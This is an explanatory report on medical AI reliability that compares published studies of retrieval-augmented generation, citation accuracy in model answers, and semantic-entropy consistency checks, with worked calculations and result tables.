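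Next, an embedding model, usually a fairly small neural network, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The software converts the user's question the same way and compares its vector with those of the chunks, usually by cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, this means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. With two-number vectors, for example, a question at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 against a chunk at (0.6, 0.8), and 0 against a chunk at (−0.6, 0.8).

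The search can return passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. It can also miss the passage that matters, because that passage may hardly resemble the question. For example, the fact that separates two diseases may be a laboratory finding that isn't in the question.

Many systems also run a keyword search, which is better at matching exact drug names and codes, and then merge the two rankings. Vollmer and colleagues scored each passage by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list. A passage ranked third in both lists scores 2/63 (0.0317), which is higher than the 1/61 + 1/70 (0.0307) for a passage ranked first in one list and tenth in the other. A slower model then processed the question together with each of the top 20 passages and ranked them again.

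The developer also has to decide how many passages to give the model. The necessary fact may be missing if there are too few, and the model has to find it among a lot of irrelevant text if there are too many. Vollmer and colleagues gave the model five, and other teams use 16 or 32.

Finally, the model writes an answer from the question and the passages. At this step it can overlook a relevant passage, follow an irrelevant one or misread the right one. *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models in Guideline-Concordant Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing* describes a misreading. A 55-year-old man had a normal result of 2.8 ng/ml on a blood test for prostate cancer. The search returned the guideline passages the model needed, but the model called the result "moderately elevated" and recommended an unnecessary repeat test. Overall, the system followed the guidelines in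 more than 95% of scenarios, compared with 60% to 75% for junior clinicians.

### An expert audit of each step

Most trials score only the final answer, so their results don't show whether the search failed or the model misread a passage. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) checked each step separately in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They used 100 questions that patients had asked on an online consultation platform and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered all 200 with and without retrieval, which gave 800 responses.

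The team broke expert answers to the questions into 1,924 "must-have statements", each a single fact that an adequate answer needs. Eighteen annotators made 80,482 judgements. Nine medical students compared the retrieved passages and the cited references with the must-have statements. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether the responses were true and complete, without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

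The researchers surveyed 35 published medical systems and built a typical one, which they call conventional RAG. It searched about 55 million articles and passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, guidelines and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. The embedding model was trained on records of real PubMed searches. For each question, the system gave the language model the top 16 passages.

Only 21.8% of those passages contained even part of a must-have fact. For 31% of questions, none of the 16 passages did. The search did better on patients' questions (28.1% of passages were relevant) than on exam questions (15.5%). Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have facts, so even a model that used them perfectly would have had to supply the rest from memory.

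With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's responses that contained no false statements fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. GPT-4o's drop was 12 responses out of 200, which chance alone could plausibly produce, and the annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as factual. This is weak evidence that retrieval harmed GPT-4o, but it does count against the assumption that retrieval reliably improves answers.

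Retrieval also changed which facts the models left out. When none of the 16 retrieved passages contained a must-have fact, Llama's completeness score for those facts fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it, because it dropped some facts it had included when answering from memory. GPT-4o's score fell less, from 58.1% to 56.4%. When a passage contained the fact and the model cited that passage, completeness rose by 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 5.2 for Llama. The second comparison is less reliable, because a model that cites a passage has usually also repeated the passage's content.

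### A safe dose that no source recommended

A genuine document can lead a model to a false statement. For example, GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a pharmacokinetic study, which measures how the body absorbs and clears a drug. The study used a 400 mg dose but did not examine which dose was safest.

The search returned a passage that mentioned a dose of the right drug, so it probably looked like a good match. The model then treated the dose the researchers had used as the dose patients should prefer. A reader who looked up the reference would find a real study containing the number 400, and would have to read closely to see that it did not support the claim. Without retrieval, the model might have made the same mistake, but it would not have had a real study to make the claim look credible.

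Other failures were cruder. When the question was whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. A better search would have prevented that error, but not necessarily the ibuprofen error, because avoiding that one also required the model to recognise what the study had and had not tested.

### Two repairs, tested on nine models

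The Yale-led team then tried two known remedies. In the first, query reformulation, the model drafts an answer without any documents, and the software uses that draft, including its reasoning, as the search query. A patient's question may list only symptoms, while the draft names possible diseases and tests, so the draft looks more like the medical texts in the collection. This technique is separate from searching for evidence to check a finished answer.

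The weakness of this method is that a wrong first guess misdirects the search. In one child's case, the draft favoured parvovirus infection, so the search returned passages about parvovirus and none about the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne disease.

The second remedy, evidence filtering, removes irrelevant passages before they reach the model. The team trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 question-passage pairs from the expert audit to classify passages as helpful or not. This filter screened the top 256 passages and passed at most 32 to the model. If it rejected them all, the model answered without documents. The filter's F1 score, which combines the share of kept passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages that are kept, was 0.62 out of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.44 on the same task without special training.

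The team tested nine models on 2,374 multiple-choice questions from five medical benchmarks. None of these questions had been used to build the filter.

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Conventional retrieval | With both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
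| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Conventional retrieval lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models. The repairs raised accuracy above that of conventional retrieval in every case, but the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 27B, still did best with no documents. GPT-5.4's loss of 2.6 points with conventional retrieval was too large to put down to chance, but the 1-point loss that remained after the repairs could be due to chance.

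On 1,278 Clinical Challenges, difficult cases published by the JAMA group of medical journals, GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% without retrieval, 80.4% with conventional retrieval and 84.4% with the repairs. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1%, 54.8% and 60.1% under the same three conditions.

Stronger models gain less from retrieval partly because they have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil. In an invented example, retrieval corrects 20% of the answers that a model would have got wrong and spoils 5% of those that it would have got right. A model that starts at 55% accuracy gains 9 percentage points and loses 2.75, so it ends up about 6 points better. A model that starts at 85% gains 3 points and loses 4.25, so it ends up about 1 point worse. The break-even point is 80% accuracy. A better search would raise it by correcting more answers and spoiling fewer.

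Kim, Sohn and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that strong models have already learned much of what is in common medical collections, and that exam questions and published cases test that same established knowledge. The best models of December 2026 are stronger than GPT-5.4, so they probably gain even less from searching textbooks and abstracts.

The evaluation covered only systems that search once, but newer ones search several times and decide what to look for as they go. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* describes a system that breaks a question into possible diagnoses and searches Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, for evidence on each. It reports consistent gains in diagnostic accuracy across 25 models, including GPT-5 and o3. The main test had only 104 questions, but the result suggests that GPT-5.4's losses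 may come partly from the simple search rather than from retrieval itself.

### Trials in which retrieval helped

The largest reduction in hallucinations comes from a study of the German guideline. Vollmer and colleagues wrote 50 questions about the guideline and had five models answer them with and without retrieval. The right passage was among the top five retrieved 92% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each answer by comparing it with the guideline's answer. It flagged any claim that contradicted the guideline's answer or established knowledge, or that contained made-up specifics.

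| Model | Answers with a hallucination, no retrieval | With the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The gain was clear for the three weaker models, but for DeepSeek and GPT-5 it could have been due to chance. Hallucinations became much rarer in all five models, including the two that gained little in accuracy. When the researchers skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, it produced no hallucinations and scored 4.96.

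The test favoured retrieval because the researchers wrote the questions from the same document that the software searched, so the document always contained the answer. The percentages also depend heavily on who rates the answers. In an earlier round, three surgeons flagged 1.3% of Mistral's unaided answers, whereas the judge flagged 36%. The researchers relied on the judge because the human raters, who were meant to be blinded, could tell which answers had used the guideline 98.5% of the time. But the judge's ratings may still reflect some of the raters' preferences, since the researchers validated the judge against the raters' scores.

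In *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Llama 3.2 11B, because hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers may have to use one. The model answered 100 invented consultations about contrast media, with and without retrieved guidance. Contrast media are dyes that make blood vessels and organs show up on a scan, and some patients react badly to them. Retrieval reduced the number of cases with hallucinations from 8 to none. For a 15 kg child, the model alone suggested 5 to 10 ml of contrast, which is far too little, but with retrieval it gave the correct 22.5 to 30 ml.

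A single radiologist judged these answers, and a result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Three larger commercial models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, also had no hallucinations, even without retrieval. The radiologist ranked all three above the small model with retrieval. Retrieval therefore brought the small model closer in quality to models that the hospital might not be allowed to use.

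*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a public health question-answering system by Xu and colleagues, which combined several pieces of retrieved evidence, cut hallucinations by more than 40%. This is a relative reduction; a 40% cut would lower a rate of 20% to 12%. The relative reduction with the German guideline was about 90%.

Vollmer and colleagues cite the main result of a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright, which pooled earlier biomedical trials and found an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.53. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this is not a 35% improvement in accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1.35 gives 3.15, which corresponds to 76% accuracy. The average benefit was therefore about six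 percentage points for a model at that level, and about two for a model that starts at 90%.

The average also combines clinical fields with very different results. The meta-analysis predates models such as GPT-5.4, so it provides little evidence on whether the best current models would benefit from retrieval.

### Trials in which it did not

In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025) gave three models the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline on preventing endocarditis, a heart infection that can follow dental work. They asked each model 28 true-or-false questions, five times each, and compared the scores with the models' earlier scores without retrieval. GPT-4o stayed at 78.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse. When the prompt began "You are an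 experienced dentist", only Claude got worse.

None of these changes was statistically significant, and each question was worth 3.6 points, so the trial is better evidence that retrieval helped little than that it did harm. The researchers suggest that the models had probably seen this well-known guideline in training. They also note that its key information, such as antibiotic regimens, is in tables, which may have hampered the search.

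The scoring may also matter. It counted expressions of uncertainty and refusals as wrong, so a fall in accuracy does not always mean a rise in hallucinations. The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet only with retrieval, and it scored 42.1%, worse than a coin toss.

Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024) found a different trade-off in an older test, *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, which gave GPT-3.5 about 70,000 documents on eye disease to search. The model invented fewer of its references, but the accuracy score that ten health professionals gave its answers to 30 questions fell from 3.52 to 3.23 out of 5. Several of the same researchers later worked on the Yale-led evaluation, so the two results are not fully independent.

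### Facts the model could not have learned

Retrieval is most clearly useful when the model can't otherwise know the answer. A hospital's own protocol, a guideline published last month and a patient's blood results are all missing from the training data. The Yale-led team notes that its benchmarks rarely include questions that depend on such information. Its negative result for GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't apply to those questions.

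Some evidence suggests that retrieved documents improve accuracy on questions that depend on local knowledge. In *Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input*, researchers gave GPT-4o 32 Japanese radiotherapy textbooks and guidelines. Its score rose from 77.0% to 84.6% on the national exam for medical physicists, and from 74.9% to 82.1% on the radiologists' board exam. By contrast, GPT-4o gained 0.2 points from conventional retrieval in the Yale-led evaluation, which used mostly familiar, English-language benchmarks. Wada and colleagues found that the improvements from retrieval were concentrated in cases that depended on institutional protocols or recently updated guidelines.

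The endocarditis trial is a small example of how retrieval can help with recent facts. In the team's earlier study, GPT-4o without retrieval still cited advice from the 2007 guideline. With the 2021 document in the collection, all the models correctly identified it as the current version. Some still chose wrong answers, so identifying the current guideline did not ensure that they applied it correctly.

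In principle, the case for retrieval is strongest for facts about individual patients, but these trials hardly test it. The Yale-led team used 2,019 real dermatology consultations, which no public model is likely to have seen. Llama 3.1 8B's first diagnosis matched the documented one in 44.2% of cases without retrieval, 52.4% with conventional retrieval and 54.7% with the repairs. But the software searched the medical literature, not the patients' charts, and the team could not send these private records to GPT-4o or GPT-5.4. Searching charts has its own difficulties, such as old medication lists that closely match a question about current drugs.

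### What is in the collection

A search of the German guideline, a single relevant document, found the right passage 92% of the time, while a search of the Yale-led team's collection of 55 million items found nothing useful for 31% of questions. A developer who knows what users will ask can avoid many irrelevant passages by choosing a few good documents.

Retrieving from a narrow collection can make answers to open-ended questions less accurate. When the Yale-led team repeated its tests of the two Llama models with Wikipedia alone, or with only textbooks, StatPearls and guidelines, accuracy on the JAMA cases was lower than without retrieval. Only the full collection helped both models on every type of question.

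The document collection also has to suit the task. In *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025) gave five open models medical exam questions along with other exam questions retrieved from a training set. Scores fell for four of the five. Llama 3 8B dropped from 55.9 to between 28.1 and 37.8 out of 100, depending on the search method. The researchers suspect that the training set was too narrow to supply the knowledge the questions required.

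Li and colleagues also deliberately added errors to their collections. In one task, models sorted notes by the social factors that affect a patient's health. With correctly labelled examples to consult, the best system scored 81.4 out of 100. When 20% of the labels were wrong it scored 75.5, about the same as with no retrieval, and when 80% were wrong it scored 13.3. On some other tasks, wrong labels made almost no difference. A model may therefore copy an error from the collection or ignore it, and a developer can't tell which without testing.

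Retrieval can look better than it is when the test questions overlap with the collection being searched, because real patients rarely match a stored case exactly. Yuan and colleagues retrieved similar past cases to help models work out where in the brain a seizure had begun. A program that copied the label of the most similar stored case, without using a language model, scored 55.7 out of 100. Its score fell to 50.4 once the researchers kept identical descriptions from appearing in both the collection and the test.

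The effect of retrieval depends on the combination of model, collection and questions, so Kim, Sohn and colleagues recommend comparing each system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever any part changes. On the benchmark questions, conventional retrieval raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 2.1 points but lowered that of GPT-5.4 by 2.6. A team that switched from the first model to the second and kept the same search would see total accuracy rise by almost 24 points, and might never notice that retrieval was now making the answers less accurate.

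## Does telling a model to cite its sources make its answers checkable?

A developer can also tell the model to name a source for each claim so that readers can check it. This works badly when the model has no documents to cite. Three models told to give PubMed IDs from memory mostly gave the IDs of papers in unrelated fields. Models do much better when they have the right documents. GPT-5.4, given clinical guidelines to quote from, attached an exact quotation to 98% of its claims, though the quotations fully supported only 76% of them.

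### Three ways a citation can fail

Suppose a model writes that a drug halves the risk of stroke in people over 75, and cites a trial. The trial may not exist, the reference may lead to a real paper about knee surgery, or it may lead to a real trial of the right drug that enrolled nobody over 70. A reader can catch the first error by searching a database and the second by glancing at the title, but has to read the paper to catch the third. GPT-4o made this third kind of error when it cited an ibuprofen study for a "safest" dose.

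*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that a source can support a claim and still be too old or too weak for the decision at hand. It also notes that a displayed citation often shows only that a source exists, and even that not always reliably. Many studies of medical references check only the bibliographic details, so the share of references they report as accurate is an upper limit on the share that are useful.

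### Why a model without search invents references

The details of a reference are arbitrary facts, which a model learns poorly unless they appear often in its training text. For an obscure paper, it may produce a plausible surname, journal and year that don't belong together. Identifiers are even harder to get right. PubMed numbers its records in order of entry, so the number, called a PMID, is unrelated to the paper's subject. Because the numbers run in sequence, almost any plausible guess belongs to some paper, whereas a wrong DOI is more likely to match no paper at all.

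Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, compared seven citation instructions on 40 medical questions, using GPT-4o and GPT-5. When asked for PMIDs, both models gave only ones that belonged to real papers, but 96.3% of GPT-4o's citations and 85.7% of GPT-5's did not support the claim. For example, GPT-5 cited a paper on laparoscopic imaging for a claim about skin emollients. When the models were asked for a written-out reference in one of five standard styles, software could match between 45% and 83% of the citations to a PubMed record, and roughly half of the matched papers supported the claim. The team used a small model it had trained to judge support from titles and abstracts. That model agreed with expert labels only about 75% of the time, so the support figures are approximate. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a model citing from memory should give the title and authors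 rather than a PMID.

Newer models still invent references when they can't search. For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) switched off search in three chatbots in March 2026 and asked each for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. The prompt told the models not to fabricate, but 85 of the 300 references (28.3%) did not exist and another 80 contained an error. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. The researchers did not test the prompt without the warning, so its effect is unknown.

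In the same test, 54% of the invented references had no DOI or PMID, compared with 14% of the accurate ones. A missing identifier is therefore a reason to suspect a reference, but having one is little reassurance, because the other 46% of the invented references had one too.

### Demanding a PubMed number for every claim

Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stronger instruction would help in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*. They wrote 36 scenarios about pairs of rare neuromuscular diseases that resemble each other, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3 gave no PMIDs, and GPT-4.1 gave two, both for papers in unrelated fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 89 references in the form "Wolfe et al., 2016". A PubMed search for "Wolfe et al., 2016" returns more than 600 results.

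The researchers then told three models to cite specific PMIDs for every clinical claim, and looked up each number in PubMed.

| Model | Distinct PMIDs | Paper in the right field | Real paper, wrong field | No such record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

The instruction made the answers look much better referenced than they were. Checking only that the record exists would have passed 94% of Claude Opus 4.6's numbers, so a useful check also has to compare the paper's subject with the claim. Even the 15.3% is based on a lenient standard that counted any paper on neuromuscular disease as relevant.

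A second language model can't replace the PubMed look-up. Three model judges rated how verifiable a set of answers was on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave GPT-4.1's plain answers an average of 4.34, although those answers contained almost no PMIDs. The average fell to 1.38 when the judges were also given a report of what PubMed held. Without the report, they seem to have scored how well referenced the text sounded.

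Ahmed and colleagues' own solution was a database of facts about the diseases, each stored with the PMID of its source paper. GPT-4.1 answered from this database and cited 203 PMIDs, all of them real and in the right field. In a separate run, GPT-4.1 compared 200 claims with the abstracts they cited. It rated 53% of the claims as following from the abstract, two as contradicting it, and the rest as on topic but going beyond it. The 99% "claim-support agreement" that the team reports is the share of claims that the abstract did not contradict.

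The team also concludes that traceable citations require a structured database, because a system given much of the same source text as plain passages cited no PMIDs. But those passages came without their PMIDs. The experiment didn't test a simpler system that kept each passage's PMID attached, and such a system might have done just as well.

### What search fixes

A model with web search can copy a reference from a page instead of reconstructing it from memory. In *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) asked three versions of ChatGPT and three of Gemini for papers on 25 guideline topics in ear, nose and throat medicine, on three consecutive days, and checked all 1,947 references by hand. The two versions with search did better than the four without it, with 51% of references accurate for ChatGPT-4.1 and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

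Between 0% and 26% of the references were wholly invented, depending on the version and the day. Many others described a real paper but got a detail wrong. Some listed authors from other papers that probably appeared on the same page, and others had a DOI with the last digit changed, which leads to a different paper.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults in a newer model. In February and March 2026, the researchers turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions and collected 350 answers with 2,736 references. Of these references, 7.1% were invented or missing from PubMed, 37.3% had a wrong PMID, and 49.3% were correct in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 answers had a faultless reference list. Search was available, but ChatGPT triggered it automatically and the researchers did not record when, so some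 of the invented references may come from answers written without a search.

The number of references requested also matters. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study, found that no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%. All came after the eleventh place in the list, and nine concerned one emerging topic. The model probably invents references when it is asked for more papers than its search has found.

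Tools built around a medical search engine can avoid invented references almost entirely. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared answers about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians. DeepSeek invented 13 of 39 citations, and ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none, but 34 of its 40 citations were mentions of guidelines too vague to look up.

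### Does the source back the sentence?

The best-known test of this question in medicine is SourceCheckup. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this software to audit seven models in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) explains how the software works, based on an earlier version. It writes questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, UpToDate (a reference work for physicians) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. It then collects each model's answer and sources, splits the answer into individual statements, and has GPT-4 judge whether any of the sources supports each one.

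Physicians reviewed hundreds of statements to test GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but the comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a consensus evens out individual differences and is therefore easier to match than one physician's opinion.

The 2025 audit covered 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. The share of answers affected is not much higher than the share of statements because unsupported statements, like other errors, cluster within answers.

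In the 2024 version, four of the five models tested often gave web addresses that led nowhere. GPT-4 with search did not, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in the sources it cited. For example, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, in which the current runs one way, but cited a source that discussed only biphasic machines, in which it runs both ways. Results were worst on questions based on Reddit posts, which most resemble what patients ask. The cited sources fully supported only 30% of GPT-4's answers to these questions.

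These models are now several generations old. In a larger study, *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models with search on 11,200 questions from 28 online communities, in fields from medicine and law to programming. They compared 761,495 sentences with the pages those sentences cited. In 30.6% of cases the sentence misrepresented its source, usually because the claim did not appear there.

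That figure matches SourceCheckup's 30%, but models may still have improved, because Seo and colleagues used a stricter test. They required support from the cited page itself, while SourceCheckup accepted it from any source in the answer. Most of the questions in the newer study were also not medical.

Seo and colleagues separately scored whether each source was a suitable type for the question. GPT-5 cited an unsuitable type in only 8.0% of cases but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in only 12.3% of cases, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable, and it relied heavily on blogs. A reader who judges an answer by the reputation of its sources would trust GPT-5 more than Claude Haiku, even though GPT-5's sentences matched their sources less often. For most models, unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common in high-stakes fields, such as health,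 as in others. GPT-4o-mini did the grading, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels. The team could download and assess only 58% of the cited pages.

### Quoting guidelines word for word

A citation to a 100-page guideline leaves the reader to find the right sentence, but a model can quote that sentence instead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 models in *Verifiable by Construction*, using 222 questions drawn from four American guidelines on cardiovascular disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Every model received the same retrieved sections for each question.

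The prompt instructed the model to answer in two or three short sentences. After each clinical claim, the model had to add a marker containing the guideline section's identifier and a short passage quoted word for word from that section. It had to leave out any claim it couldn't support with a real quotation, and to say so if the sections didn't contain an answer.

The researchers checked the answers in four steps:

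1. A language model picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim.
2. Software checked whether each claim had a citation attached.
3. Software searched the cited section for the quoted words. It allowed differences in capitals, symbols and spacing, and gaps marked by an ellipsis.
4. A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the question, the claim and the quotations, and decided whether the quotations backed all of the claim, part of it or none of it.

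Searching for the quoted words requires no medical judgement, since the passage is either in the section or not. The judge's decisions in the last step are less certain, but on 70 test pairs they agreed with those of two human annotators 91% and 89% of the time. The table shows the share of all claims that remained after each step for eight of the models.

| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | Quotation backs at least part | Quotation backs all |
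|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |

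Some small models failed at the early steps. GPT-4.1-mini often put all its citations at the end of the answer, and a third of its quotations did not match the text. The stronger models had almost no failures until the last step. Software found all 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations in the cited sections, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims.

The typical fault was a detail that the quotation didn't cover. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should take 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The passage it quoted gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week, so a reader would have to open the guideline to check that.

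When the judge searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had received, it found the missing evidence for most of the partly backed claims, which raised the total from 37.1% to 85.1%. For GPT-5.4 the total rose to 92.7%. The 37.1% is therefore not an accuracy score, because most of the claims were based on the guideline and the model had quoted too little of it.

Part of the problem was the prompt, which asked for a "SHORT" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the share of fully backed claims rose to 88.2% for GPT-5.4 and 54.0% for Claude Opus 5. Quotations became 27% longer on average. Only GPT-4.1-mini got worse, falling to 8.3%. Developers can easily make this change, but they should test it on the model they use.

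The results also depend on which model judges the claims. Among GPT-5.4's claims that had an exact quotation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated 76.9% as fully supported and Grok 4.3 rated only 64.1% that way. The test conditions were also favourable because the researchers generated each question from a passage in the guidelines, so an answer always existed.

*Evidotes* (2026), which describes a tool that adds quoted evidence to health posts on social media, reports a similar gap between how often quotations were accurate and how often they supported the claim. Of 621 quotations, 97% matched the source, including a fifth of the total that were close paraphrases. A doctor then reviewed 50 claims with faithful quotations and found that the quoted source directly supported 43.

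### A checkable answer can still be false

None of these studies compared the accuracy of the same model's answers with and without a citation instruction, so there is no direct evidence that the instruction makes answers more truthful. It could make them more truthful if the model left out claims it couldn't support, as Zhang and colleagues' prompt required. But their questions always had an answer in the guidelines, so the test shows little about how often a model would leave out claims when the evidence is missing.

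The quality of a model's references is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored above the senior trainees' average on an orthopaedic exam, but it invented or misrepresented a third of its references. These faulty references appeared in both right and wrong answers.

An accurate citation can accompany a dangerous statement if the source is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues planted 15 false facts in their database. GPT-4.1 gave the correct information in 12 cases and a mix of correct and false information in one, but it repeated the falsehood in the other two. One of these was that corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where they are standard treatment. The researchers count all 15 as detectable because a clinician could trace each claim to its source. But the clinician would have to check the source, and Seo and colleagues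 note that users rarely open the pages an answer cites.

Checking also takes time. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that identifying the paper behind an ambiguous author-and-year reference takes two to five minutes per claim. In Jin and colleagues' test, GPT-5 averaged 19 to 36 claims per answer, depending on the citation style. At two minutes each, checking 36 claims would take more than an hour. An exact quotation beside each claim should cut the time per claim to seconds, but these studies did not measure whether readers who see the quotations catch more errors.

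## Does asking the same question several times reveal invented answers?

Consistency sampling asks a model the same question several times and looks for disagreement among its answers. Unlike citations, which help only if someone checks them against the source, this method needs no source. In a test on radiology images, it withheld about three-quarters of GPT-4o's wrong answers, but also 30% of its right ones. It misses any error that the model repeats every time.

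### Why disagreement is a warning sign

A model that has learned a fact well puts nearly all of the probability on answers with the same meaning. Otherwise, the probability spreads over several plausible answers, and each run may give a different one. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. In some runs a model correctly names the G12C form of the KRAS protein, and in others it names G12D, a different mutation, sounding equally confident each time.

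The more often a model gives the same wrong answer, the more samples it takes to expose the error. If it gives that answer 80% of the time, three samples will all contain it in 51% of cases, ten samples in 11% and 15 samples in 3.5%. At 99%, 15 samples will all contain it in 86% of cases.

Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of the answers, because comparing their wording doesn't work well. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are worded differently but mean the same thing, while G12C and G12D differ by one letter and would call for different drugs.

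### From 15 answers to one number

The calculation has four steps:

1. The software asks the model the question several times, usually 10 or 15, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. It puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true as well.
3. It works out each group's share of the answers, p.
4. It multiplies each p by its logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign, which gives the formula −Σ p log p.

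Suppose 15 answers fall into groups of 12, 2 and 1. The largest group's share is 12/15, or 0.8. The base-10 logarithm of 0.8 is −0.097, so this group contributes 0.8 × 0.097 = 0.078. The other two contribute 0.117 and 0.078, for a total of 0.27. If the developer has set a threshold of 0.3, the software lets the answer through.

| Group sizes | Sum | Semantic entropy | Threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
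| 15 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| 12, 2, 1 | 0.078 + 0.117 + 0.078 | 0.27 | Passes |
| 9, 6 | 0.133 + 0.159 | 0.29 | Passes |
| 9, 4, 2 | 0.133 + 0.153 + 0.117 | 0.40 | Fails |
| 15 groups of 1 | 15 × 0.078 | 1.18 | Fails |

The third row shows how lenient this threshold is when there are only two competing answers. If a model named G12C in nine runs and G12D in six, the software would still let the answer through. Developers also need to check which logarithm a published threshold uses, because natural logarithms give values 2.3 times as large as base-10 logarithms do.

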